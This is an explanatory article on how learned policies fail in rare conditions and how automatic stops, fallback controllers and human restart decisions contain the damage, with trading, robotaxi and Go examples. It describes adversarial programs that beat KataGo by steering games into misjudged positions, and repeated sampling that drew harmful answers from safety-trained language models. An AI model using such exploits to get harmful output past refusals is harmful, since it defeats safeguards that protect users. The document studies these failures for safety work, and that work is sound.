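# Rare-condition failures of learned policies, and how automatic stops and human decisions contain them

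## Learned policies, rare conditions and containment: the basic terms

In control engineering and machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation a system may meet. A thermostat's policy can be a single line written by an engineer, such as "below 19 degrees, turn on the heat." A *learned policy* comes from training instead. Engineers fit it to records of past situations, or let a program try actions and reinforce the ones that work well. This usually produces a neural network, and engineers can observe its behaviour but cannot work it out by reading the network. Learned policies drive cars, move robots, trade securities and operate software for people, usually well. Their weakness is the *rare condition*, a kind of situation so infrequent that training and testing include few or no examples of it.

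### A policy with $100 million

Suppose a firm trains a learned policy on ten years of prices, then gives it $100 million to trade futures on a share index. The situations in those ten years, and how often each occurred, make up the *training distribution*. Sharp falls in that period tended to reverse within the hour, so the policy learned to buy when prices fall sharply.

The case is invented but plausible. ESMA (2026), the European Union's markets regulator, cites the extended use of AI in algorithmic trading in a briefing for national supervisors. Computer Weekly published *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) in July. By November, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude and amplify volatility, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify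 market stress*.

The policy's *average performance* is each possible result multiplied by its chance, added up. For one day's trading, with no safeguards in place:

| Kind of day | Chance | Result | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gain | 55% | +$500,000 | +$275,000 |
| Ordinary loss | 44.95% | −$500,000 | −$224,750 |
| Rare condition | 0.05% | −$60 million | −$30,000 |
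| All days | 100% | | +$20,250 |

Over a year of 250 trading days, that comes to about $5 million, a respectable return of 5 per cent. But on one day in 2,000, the policy loses three-fifths of the capital. This is a *tail failure*, which is improbable on any one occasion but very damaging when it happens. (The tail is the thin end of a probability distribution.) In ten years of trading, the chance of at least one such day is about 71 per cent. A test of 1,000 days has about a 61 per cent chance (0.9995^1,000) of containing no such day, and a firm that saw none in its test would expect to make about $12.6 million a year.

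Even the correct average overstates the policy's performance, because it assumes that the firm refills the account to $100 million after each disaster. If the policy must trade with whatever is left, and its gains and losses scale with its capital, then long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the daily growth factors, 0.55 ln(1.005) + 0.4495 ln(0.995) + 0.0005 ln(0.4), which is roughly 0.00003 a day, or 0.8 per cent a year. Growth is this low because an account that has lost 60 per cent needs a gain of 150 per cent to recover.

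In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) argue that expected performance is a weak guide when rare situations cause most of the damage. Their driving example is a recall by the driverless-taxi company Waymo over a software fault that could lead its cars to pass stopped school buses. A US regulator disclosed the recall in December 2025.

### Prevention and containment

The firm can try to reduce either of two numbers in the rare-condition row. Prevention aims to lower the 0.05 per cent chance. For example, the firm could find more data on crashes and retrain the policy so that it no longer buys during them, though ten years of prices may include only one such day, and a policy learns little from one example. *Containment* leaves the chance unchanged and aims to reduce the $60 million loss by limiting the harm of a failure once it has begun. If containment held the loss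 to $12 million, the rare condition would take $6,000 off the daily average instead of $30,000, and the average would rise to $44,250, before subtracting the cost of any unnecessary stops.

Containment starts from a *trigger*, a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that sets off an action. A firm will usually want several, from mild to severe, and a *trigger-to-action map* gives each of them an action, an owner and a condition for resuming. Here is one for the example, with the loss measured from the account's highest value:

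| Step | Trigger | Action | Owner | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Loss of $3 million | Alert the risk desk; the policy trades on | Risk officer on duty | None needed |
| Reduce | Loss of $5 million | Sell half of every position; halve the size limits | Risk officer on duty | Automatic, once the loss is back under $3 million |
| Freeze | Loss of $7.5 million | Cancel open orders; accept only orders that shrink a position | Head of risk | Head of risk agrees |
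| Close out | Loss of $10 million | Switch the policy off; sell everything | Head of risk | Head of risk agrees in writing, after a review of the cause |

*Escalation* means moving down the table. The second step is *de-risking*, which means reducing what the policy can lose or damage, for example by lowering a vehicle's speed or giving a software agent fewer permissions. The last step is a *stop-out rule*, which ends or suspends a policy's activity when its cumulative loss reaches a set limit.

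Hedge funds apply similar rules to human traders. eFinancialCareers' *Hedge fund Millennium spells out why zombie portfolio managers exist*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a Millennium portfolio manager who is down more than 7.5 per cent is almost certainly out. Also citing the Journal, it reports that a manager with $1 billion would have that capital halved after losing $50 million and would probably lose the job after losing $75 million.

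*Tail-Safe Hedging* (2025) sets out responses to three levels of severity for a learned policy that trades to offset the risk of existing positions. A safety layer checks every trade. If the layer corrects a trade, the system logs the correction and carries on. If one of the layer's limits has to be relaxed, trading partly freezes and staff have a day to find the cause. If the layer's solver fails, the system falls back on a plain optimiser and staff have four hours. The paper's table lists an owner for each severity but has no column for resuming normal operation.

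### One incident from beginning to end

At ten o'clock one Tuesday, the invented account is at its highest value, $100 million. Several large funds need cash and start selling at whatever price they can get. The rare condition has now arisen, but nothing has gone wrong yet because the policy holds only a small position. At 10:10 the index drops sharply and the policy buys, as it did profitably in training. Harm begins when the index drops again and the new purchase loses money.

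At 10:30 the loss reaches $3 million and the first trigger fires. The risk officer reads the alert and sees a position that on most earlier days would have come good. Ten minutes later, at $5 million, a program sells half of it. The freeze follows at 10:55, and the remaining half goes on losing money, because freezing a position does not get rid of it. (A freeze that blocked every order would even prevent the firm from selling. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, defines a kill switch as a control that immediately disables a participant's trading, and adds that it may still let through orders that reduce risk.)

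At 11:05, with the loss at $10 million, the stop-out rule switches the policy off. A *fallback controller*, a simple and well-understood program that does nothing except sell in equal slices, takes over and sells the last contract at 11:25. The account now holds $88 million in cash and no positions. This is the system's *safe state*, a condition in which it can remain without doing further harm. Without the stop, the policy would have kept buying until the close and lost the full $60 million.

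The loss was $12 million against a limit of $10 million because another $2 million was lost in the twenty minutes between the trigger and the end of the action. That delay can be much longer. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) describes a small fleet of automated traders whose stop-losses could not execute from 13 to 25 August because of a deliberate configuration change. Other processes closed 30 positions in that time. The market happened to rally, and leaving out those trades makes the results worse for two of the four agents, one of which falls from a gain of 9.9 percentage points to a loss of 4.7. In a falling market, the same outage would have let the stop-losses trigger without containing the losses.

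The safe state depends on the system and the fault. In *Minimal risk condition* (2023), the British standards body BSI defines it for driverless vehicles as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision when a trip cannot continue. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might stop where it is.

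The firm's stop at 11:05 is a *latched stop*, which means it stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, even if the trigger has cleared. In this case the trigger cannot clear by itself, because an account without positions neither gains nor loses. The loss will stay at $12 million until somebody decides to measure from a new starting point. *Resumption*, giving authority back to the policy, therefore requires choosing new limits as well as lifting the old stop.

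*Agentic, Context-Aware Risk Intelligence in the Internet of Value* (2026) describes a small-scale case involving both an automatic stop and human approvals. A live agent bought a token in amounts of 0.10 SOL (the currency of the Solana network) each time the token's price fell below a set level, and the agent's stop-loss fired twice. A person recorded an approval before each increase in the agent's spending cap, including one from 3 to 5 SOL a day. When trading resumed, the stop-loss was active again, with the pool's new liquidity, about $4,661, as its baseline. Outsiders can use the public record to reconstruct who allowed what, but not to determine whether it was wise to raise the cap of an agent that buys when prices fall.

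The law gives little guidance on when a stopped system may resume operation. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies when operation may resume. The EU's AI Act requires that a high-risk system can "come to a halt in a safe state", but gives little detail on what a safe state is.

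### Three roles for a person

People can be involved at different points, which the usual phrase "human oversight" does not distinguish. The firm might require a trader to approve each order before it goes to the exchange. It might let the policy trade freely while the risk officer watches, with a button to stop it. Or it might automate both trading and stopping, and give the head of risk only the power to switch the policy back on.

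Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, in effect distinguish an approver from a supervisor by what happens if the person does nothing. A system that requires approval does not act until the person gives it, even if approval is routine. Under supervision, the system acts by default, and the person can prevent or change what it does. Engineers more often call the approver a human in the loop and the supervisor a human on the loop. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) ties the choice between them to speed, with approval suited to actions slow enough for a person to evaluate each one and supervision suited to faster actions.

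Baum and Laux have no separate name for the only person allowed to restart a trading policy. The policy trades and stops without that person, but it stays stopped until that person restarts it. By their test, the person is a gate on the decision to resume and has no part in any other decision. Their scheme allows this because they apply the labels to one decision process at a time. In their example, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in.

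One person may hold several of these powers, which is convenient but sometimes unwise. FIA recommends that a trader with access to an exchange's kill switch not be able to override a stop that the broker has invoked. This prevents the person with the most to gain from further trading from deciding whether it continues.

### Four views, and where they part

Opinions about the $100 million policy, and about its counterparts in cars, robots and software, fall into four groups.

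1. The firm should train, test and measure the policy until failures in rare conditions are acceptably rare and small, and only then release it.
2. Fixed rules should stop the policy as soon as a trigger fires, without waiting for a person.
3. A person should decide whether to stop, because a person can weigh circumstances that no trigger measures.
4. Rules should do the stopping automatically, and only a person should be able to restart.

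Few people hold only one of these views. A firm that relies on stop-outs, for example, still tests its policy first. People differ on which view to emphasize because they disagree about three matters of fact.

One difficulty is detection. At 10:30 the risk officer could not tell whether a loss of $3 million was the start of a disaster or an unlucky half-hour. CAIA, an association for alternative investment, remarks that people who hire and fire fund managers can seldom be sure whether a bad result reflects poor luck or poor skill. A trigger based on losses can fire only after some harm has occurred. A trigger that monitored the market for signs of forced selling could fire earlier, if it could detect a condition that its designers had hardly ever seen.

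Stopping a policy can also do harm. A *false stop*, in which a trigger halts a policy that was working properly, loses the gains the policy would have made. A justified stop can do damage too. At 11:05 the fallback controller started selling into a market that was short of buyers, and if other firms had similar limits, they would have been selling as well. In *Are we underestimating changes in financial markets?*, a speech he gave as governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey (2025) described this risk in large hedge funds whose teams trade independently. He said these funds could amplify the market's moves if their risk rules make the teams cut positions aggressively in a shock. The case for having someone look before a stop happens is stronger when stopping could do more harm.

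The last is human performance, meaning whether the risk officer would press the button at 10:30, and whether the head of risk, with clients asking about lost profits, would restart the policy too soon. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that remained after screening. In many of those, nobody had the authority or the technical means to stop the system. But people also fail to use a stop button when they have one. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee pressed the stop button, which was marked and within the riders' reach. The man died ten days later.

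## Why a policy that works on most data fails in rare conditions

The forced selling that cost the trading firm $12 million was unlike almost all the price falls in the firm's ten years of data. Such failures have at least six causes: training that averages over examples, gaps in the data, mistakes that build on one another, confident extrapolation, events that designers wrongly think impossible, and defects that every copy of a policy shares. These causes overlap, and it can be hard to tell after an accident which one led to it.

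A driverless taxi from Zoox, which Amazon owns, had a failure of this kind on 20 June 2026. The car, with nobody inside, approached a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not marked off with cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox filed with the US road-safety regulator, the car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It reversed with guidance from a remote worker, and the emergency crews then put cones across two of the three through lanes. The fire was in Las Vegas, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. Nobody was hurt. Zoox recalled the software in all 105 of its cars because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations. Zoox left the recall form's field for the cause of the defect blank, so the case can illustrate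 several of the six causes but cannot prove any of them.

The rarity of the condition is disputed. Zoox reviewed its records and found no other event of the kind. But in a letter to developers on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described a pattern of driverless cars entering emergency scenes or failing to respond to flares, smoke and cones, and wrote that "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" Both may be right, because fires are common in any large city, but a fleet of 105 cars may meet only one where smoke hides the scene and there are no cones. For a learned policy, the frequency that matters is the one in its training data, which can be far lower than the frequency in the world.

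### Averaging

Most training programs adjust a network to reduce its *mean loss*, a measure of error averaged over the training examples. A condition that makes up a fraction p of the examples therefore contributes only p times its own average loss to the mean.

Suppose the firm's data cover 2,500 trading days, one of them a day of forced selling. The network's loss is 1 on each ordinary day and 100 on that day, so the mean is (2,499 × 1 + 100)/2,500, or about 1.04. Halving the loss on the rare day would lower the mean by 0.02. Cutting the loss on ordinary days by 2 per cent would lower it by about the same amount, and is probably easier because the network has 2,499 of those days to learn from.

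Averaging does less damage when the training loss is proportional to the real cost. Measured in dollars, the rare condition wipes out more than half of what the firm would otherwise earn on average, which is hard to overlook. But many policies learn by copying an expert's actions, and that kind of training usually counts a wrong action during a crash the same as one on a quiet afternoon. Tail-aware training addresses this problem by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes.

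Giving a crash extra weight in training helps only up to a point. A large network can bring its loss close to zero on every training example, including the crash, and after that the extra weight makes little difference. The network has then fitted that one crash, but the next crash will be different.

### Coverage

Training data often contain no example of a rare condition. For example, a condition might occur in one episode in 100,000, where an episode is one complete run of a task, such as a taxi trip. If episodes are independent, the chance that 100,000 training episodes all lack the condition is (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 37 per cent, and the chance that exactly one contains it is about the same. A fleet that makes a million trips a day would encounter the condition about ten times a day.

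Growth alone can expose a policy to conditions it never encountered at a smaller scale. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo spreads to 15 US cities and beyond, its cars keep encountering situations for which they have no prepared response.

If there are a thousand different rare conditions, each occurring once in 100,000 episodes, together they occur in about 1 per cent of episodes. A training set of 100,000 episodes will lack 368 of these conditions on average, and a fleet that makes a million trips a day will encounter the missing ones about 3,700 times a day.

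*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an online essay, argues that fixing each failure as it appears cannot bring the failure rate close to zero. Its example is a car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to produce a new kind of failure. The essay counts 100⁶, or a trillion, places where problems can occur. (Counting each set of six subsystems once gives about 1.2 billion, still far too many to fix one by one.) A reader replied that a large number of possible failures does not mean that failures are likely. Another argued that a product becomes valuable once its failure rate drops below some threshold, and that in some fields testing can bring the rate that low.

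A fleet's failure rate depends on the combined probability of the conditions that still cause failures, not on how many there are. If a few conditions account for most of that probability, fixing failures one at a time works well. If a thousand conditions are equally likely, each fix removes only a thousandth of it.

### Compounding error

A policy can also cause a rare condition through its own mistakes. For example, in *imitation learning*, a network learns to copy an expert from data that contain only the situations the expert got into. A network that copies a careful driver has few examples of a car with two wheels off the road, so if a small steering error puts the car there, the network is more likely to make a second error.

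Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated the worst case in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a task has T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the network chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. The chance that its first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε. In the worst case, it never recovers and receives a penalty of 1 at every step from then on, for a total of at most T. Adding up over the T steps at which the first mistake could come gives an extra penalty of at most ε × T × T, or εT².

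With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, out of a possible 100. If errors did not compound, the cost would be εT, or 0.1. The bound is somewhat loose. If every step carried an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a mistake with no recovery, the expected cost would be about 4.9, because a late mistake affects fewer steps. Even so, doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the cost.

Later theory shows that this quadratic growth is avoidable when mistakes can be repaired quickly. In 2011 Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, proposed DAgger, in which the network acts, the expert supplies the correct action for each situation the network reached, and the network trains again with these examples added to its data. The cost then grows as uεT, where ε is the error rate in the situations the network itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if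 the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always repair the damage within two steps, u is about 2, and the cost in the example is about 0.2. If a mistake is beyond repair, u can be as large as T, and the cost can again grow with the square of T.

An expert who can answer questions throughout training is expensive, but *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra, 2024) showed that recorded demonstrations are sometimes enough. The cost grows with the square of T only if mistakes are spread across many episodes. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the network makes an average of 0.1 mistakes per episode in the expert's situations. If each spoiled episode contains one mistake, 10 per cent of episodes are spoiled and the average cost is up to 10, whereas if each contains a hundred, only 0.1 per cent are spoiled and the average cost is up to 0.1. Training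 with the logarithmic loss, a standard choice, limits the share of episodes that go wrong. The cost then need grow only in proportion to T, provided that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the same network acts at every step, and that network can represent the expert's policy.

Imitation is less reliable when the action is a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, than when it is a choice from a list, because a policy never copies a continuous action exactly. Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions Are Continuous* (2025) that the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that settles by itself after a disturbance. Sufficiently varied demonstrations can prevent this.

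The firm's trading policy did not learn by imitation, but it had a similar problem. Its own buying left it with a large losing position in a falling market, a situation that few of its training episodes would have contained.

### Confident extrapolation

A network gives an action for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data, and nothing in an ordinary network makes its confidence fall in such cases. Suppose a policy chooses between buying and waiting by scoring each option and converting the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. The probability of buying is then 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the score for buying minus the score for waiting. Suppose d is 0.8 times the index's fall in percentage points, because that slope fitted the training data. After a fall of 1 per cent, the probability of buying is 69 per cent. After a fall of 10 per cent, it is 99.97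 per cent, even if no day in the training data had a fall of more than 3 per cent.

Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved a general version of this example for a common type of network in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (2019). As an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction, the network's confidence in one of its answers approaches 100 per cent.

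An input can look ordinary to a person and still be outside the training data. In *RoboFail*, Sagar and Senanayake (2024) tested policies for simulated robots on tasks such as stacking and pushing. They trained a second program to change the scene, for example by making the cube red or the table green, and rewarded it whenever the robot then failed. Small changes were often enough to cause a failure. One policy that succeeded in its training scene failed when the table was red.

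*RoboFail* gives a "failure probability" for each change, which is the probability that the second program chooses that change. The figures for a policy therefore always sum to 1, so they indicate where the policy is relatively weak but not how often it fails. A policy that seldom fails could have the same figures as one that fails constantly.

### The Go experiments

The strongest experimental evidence comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones on a grid and capture groups of them by surrounding them. KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, called an *adversary*, only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network during training and while choosing its moves,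 but it had to follow the ordinary rules.

The researchers' first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then gave KataGo a fixed rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

So they trained another adversary against the protected version, and it found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. Training this adversary took 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. It won 97 per cent of games against the unprotected KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Even at ten million positions a move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo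 lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo only by steering the game into positions that KataGo evaluates incorrectly. A Go expert among the researchers learned the method from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed just one move before its opponent captured the ring. A trigger based on that estimate would usually have fired too late to save the game.

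KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which a ring capture was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network, even when that network searched just 32 positions a move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions a move.

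Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own, which had by then grown to a few tenths of a per cent of its practice games. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary looked for a winning attack and KataGo trained against it, with 18 per cent of KataGo's practice games devoted to the attack. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The team trained new adversaries against each defence.

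| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the attack won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice positions, May 2023 | Altered ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Altered ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
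| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because more search makes KataGo harder to beat. The elongated ring, for example, won only 4 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI, reports a 27 per cent win rate for the attack on the December 2023 network at 65,536 positions. The May 2024 network had trained against that attack, but a newer attack beat it 56 per cent of the time with the same amount of search.

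These results show that averaging cannot be the main cause. A tiny share of the practice games was enough to teach KataGo to resist a particular attack, yet devoting 18 per cent of the games to attacks did not protect it from the next variation. What KataGo learned from one ring carried over poorly to another, although people find the different rings about equally easy to handle.

KataGo's developer had suggested that its type of network uses a local method to judge whether a group of stones is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. The vision transformer's defeat counts against that explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges, which would leave them out of its training data.

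No defence in either study stopped a newly trained adversary, although some increased the computation an attack needed. The most recent network tested dates from May 2024, so the win rate against today's KataGo could be higher or lower. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still protect a Go program completely. The obstacle in their nine rounds was that finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

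The experiments provide little evidence about how often such a weakness would appear by chance. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did. How well the result applies to other policies therefore depends on whether anyone is searching for their weaknesses. Other traders can profit from a trading policy's mistakes, so they have a strong reason to search for them. A robotaxi near a fire has no such opponent, and its failure rate depends on how often it encounters smoke.

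### Misjudged rare events in an unchanging world

A black swan is a rare event with extreme consequences. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Hypothesis on Black Swan in Unchanging Environments* that one can arise even in a world whose probabilities never change, if people treat an event with a small probability as impossible and overestimate the reward of the action that leads to it. If they are right, a rare failure does not require the changes people often blame, such as a shift in the market or in road conditions after the policy was trained.

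A trading simulator could contain both errors. If the firm trains its policy in a simulator where there is always a buyer near the last price, a market without buyers has zero probability, and buying during a fall looks better than it is. The policy can learn the simulator perfectly and still be wrong about the market. More simulated data would not help, so this cause is different from a shortage of data.

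In the model, people perceive a distorted version of the world, in which one function alters the rewards and another alters the probabilities. The distortion does no harm if there is only one decision to make or the world has only two possible states, because it doesn't change how the options rank. In larger problems, it can change which policy looks best. The main theorem shows that a minimum gap remains between the learned policy and the best one even with no estimation error. The gap depends on how badly people misjudge the rewards of some events, how many such events there are, and how probable the least likely of them is.

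The theorem is more convincing than its examples. Lee and colleagues say that only investors' perception of Lehman Brothers changed in the 72 hours before it collapsed in 2008. But investors who lose confidence in a bank also withdraw their money, which changes the bank. In another example, people pay a premium of 15 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of only 10. They take a rare loss too seriously, which is the opposite of thinking it impossible.

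Lee and colleagues also study how long it takes for a misjudged event to occur, as a guide to how often people should revise their model of the world. If the event occurs on one trading day in 2,000, the firm would wait an average of eight years before it could use market data to correct its simulator.

### Shared failure

Copies of a policy respond in the same way to the same input, so they make the same mistakes, while a firm's human traders can be expected to make different ones. Suppose a hundred funds each have a 0.05 per cent chance of a disaster on any given day. If their policies fail independently, there is one disaster every 20 days on average, and it is practically impossible for all the funds to fail on the same day. If the funds run copies of one policy in the same market, the average number of disasters is unchanged, but all hundred funds fail on the same day, once every 2,000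 days on average.

According to Zoox's recall report to NHTSA, 100 per cent of the vehicles have the defect. Waymo's recalls of November 2026, over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Whether copies of a policy also fail at the same moment depends on how many of them encounter the condition at once. Smoke from one fire affects the cars on a few streets, whereas a sharp fall in an index affects every policy that trades it.

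A backup policy is also less useful if it fails in the same situations as the first. If two policies each fail in one situation in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail in one situation in a million. If the second is a copy of the first, both will fail in one in 1,000. A policy from a different developer should do better, but its failures may not be fully independent either. Wang and colleagues' ring-attack program, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs, without any adjustment. These rates are low, but the program won those games even though it loses to amateurs. People have since used ring attacks to beat both programs, as well as FineArt, from the Chinese company Tencent.

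A developer can at least apply the same repair to every copy of a policy. Zoox decided on the recall on 7 July and then strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires. On 15 July, 25 days after the incident, it released new software to every affected car in use on public roads.

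## The first view: reduce and measure rare failures before release

Preventing a failure removes the need for a trigger, a fallback controller and a decision about restarting. If the trading policy's rare loss never occurred, the policy would earn an average of $50,250 a day, compared with $44,250 if containment limited the loss to $12 million. The firm would also avoid the cost of false stops.

Some failures also cause harm before a person or an automatic stop can act. A trading loss grows over an hour or more, so a rule can limit it. But a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can give someone working instructions for a poison in a single answer, and stopping it after that answer is too late. People who hold the first view therefore want developers to train against rare failures, measure how often these failures still occur, and release a policy only if the rate is low enough.

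### Training for the worst days

Tail-aware training needs a measure of how bad the worst outcomes are. The usual measure is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases. At the 99.9 per cent level, it is the average loss on the worst 0.1 per cent of days. For the trading policy, half of those are rare-condition days, which cost $60 million each, and half are ordinary losing days, which cost $500,000 each. Its CVaR is the average of the two losses, $30.25 million.

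A related measure, value at risk, is only the threshold at which the worst fraction begins. For this policy it is $500,000, and it would still be $500,000 if the rare loss were $6 million instead of $60 million.

Suppose retraining produces a more cautious policy that gains $460,000 on a good day instead of $500,000 but loses only $20 million in the rare condition.

| Policy | Average result per day | CVaR (worst 0.1% of days) |
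|---|---|---|
| Original | +$20,250 | $30.25 million |
| Cautious | +$18,250 | $10.25 million |
| Original, with the rare loss contained at $12 million | +$44,250 | $6.25 million |

A training program that maximises the average selects the original policy over the cautious one. Adding a requirement to keep CVaR below $15 million makes it select the cautious policy, at a cost of $2,000 a day. Containment looks better than either policy, but its figures leave out false stops and assume that the triggers fire and the fallback controller finds buyers. The firm could also combine containment with the cautious policy.

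CVaR is hard to estimate because it depends on so little data. The worst 0.1 per cent of 2,500 trading days is two or three days, so one day more or less can change the estimate a lot. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, makes it possible to use more of the data. For many distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold roughly follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that an excess is larger than x is then (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the chance falls as x grows. A developer can fit σ and ξ to the moderately bad outcomes and then calculate how bad the worst ones are likely to be. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) estimates CVaR this way while a policy is still learning, which requires choosing a new threshold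 very many times.

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the same curves to policies that learn by trial and error under a cost limit, where the cost might count how often a robot enters a hazard zone. Most such methods keep the average cost per episode below the limit. This one adds an excess calculated from the fitted curve to that average and keeps the sum below the limit.

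For example, suppose the limit is 25, the average cost is 15, and 40 episodes in 100 cost more than 15. If the fit gives σ = 5 and ξ = 0.2, then one in ten of those 40 episodes exceeds 15 by more than (5/0.2) × (0.1^−0.2 − 1), or 14.6. About 4 episodes in 100 therefore cost more than 29.6. The average is well within the limit, but this extreme quantile exceeds it, so training has to reduce the cost further. The program also replays episodes with extreme costs or rewards more often than others, so that the policy learns more from them.

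Gao and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks. In four, a robot moves around a space with hazards or boundaries, and in the other four it runs under a speed limit. They scored each method by dividing its average return by the share of episodes that broke the limit (plus a small constant). Their method scored higher than four others on seven tasks. On the eighth it scored 0.213, and the best score was 0.214. Some of its leads were just as small, but on one running task it scored 0.250, compared with 0.132 for a standard method that limits only the average cost. The extra training time was about half an hour on a run of eleven and a half hours.

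The paper claims zero constraint violations, but its evidence is curves of average cost, the measure that Gao and colleagues criticise, so single episodes may still have broken the limit. The method also worked with as few as 10 or 20 samples for fitting its curve. However, a curve fitted to 20 samples gives information mainly about costs that recur every few dozen episodes, and none about a condition that occurs once in 100,000 episodes and never came up in training.

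### How many clean tests are enough?

After training, the developer has to find out how often the policy still fails. The obvious way is to run it many times and count the failures. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np). That chance drops to 5 per cent when np is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that p is below 3/n.

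To show that a policy fails less than once in 10 million trips, a developer therefore needs 30 million trips without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47 million trips. If Zoox's 105 cars each made 20 trips a day, 30 million trips would take 39 years. The trading firm would need 6,000 trading days, or 24 years, without a disaster to show that disasters occur less than once in 2,000 trading days. Strictly, the count restarts with each new version of the policy.

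Even in simulation, random testing can take more episodes than training. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind trained policies to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the median policy fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fall. The team also compared 50 versions of a humanoid policy, and 36 never fell during random testing, so the results could not be used to rank those 36 by safety.

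Language models have a similar problem because they choose each word or piece of a word at random, according to probabilities they compute. The same request can therefore produce a refusal thousands of times and a harmful answer once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. A tester who reads one answer per request would miss nearly all of this risk, but users of a popular chatbot would encounter it.

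### Searching for failures without distorting the rate

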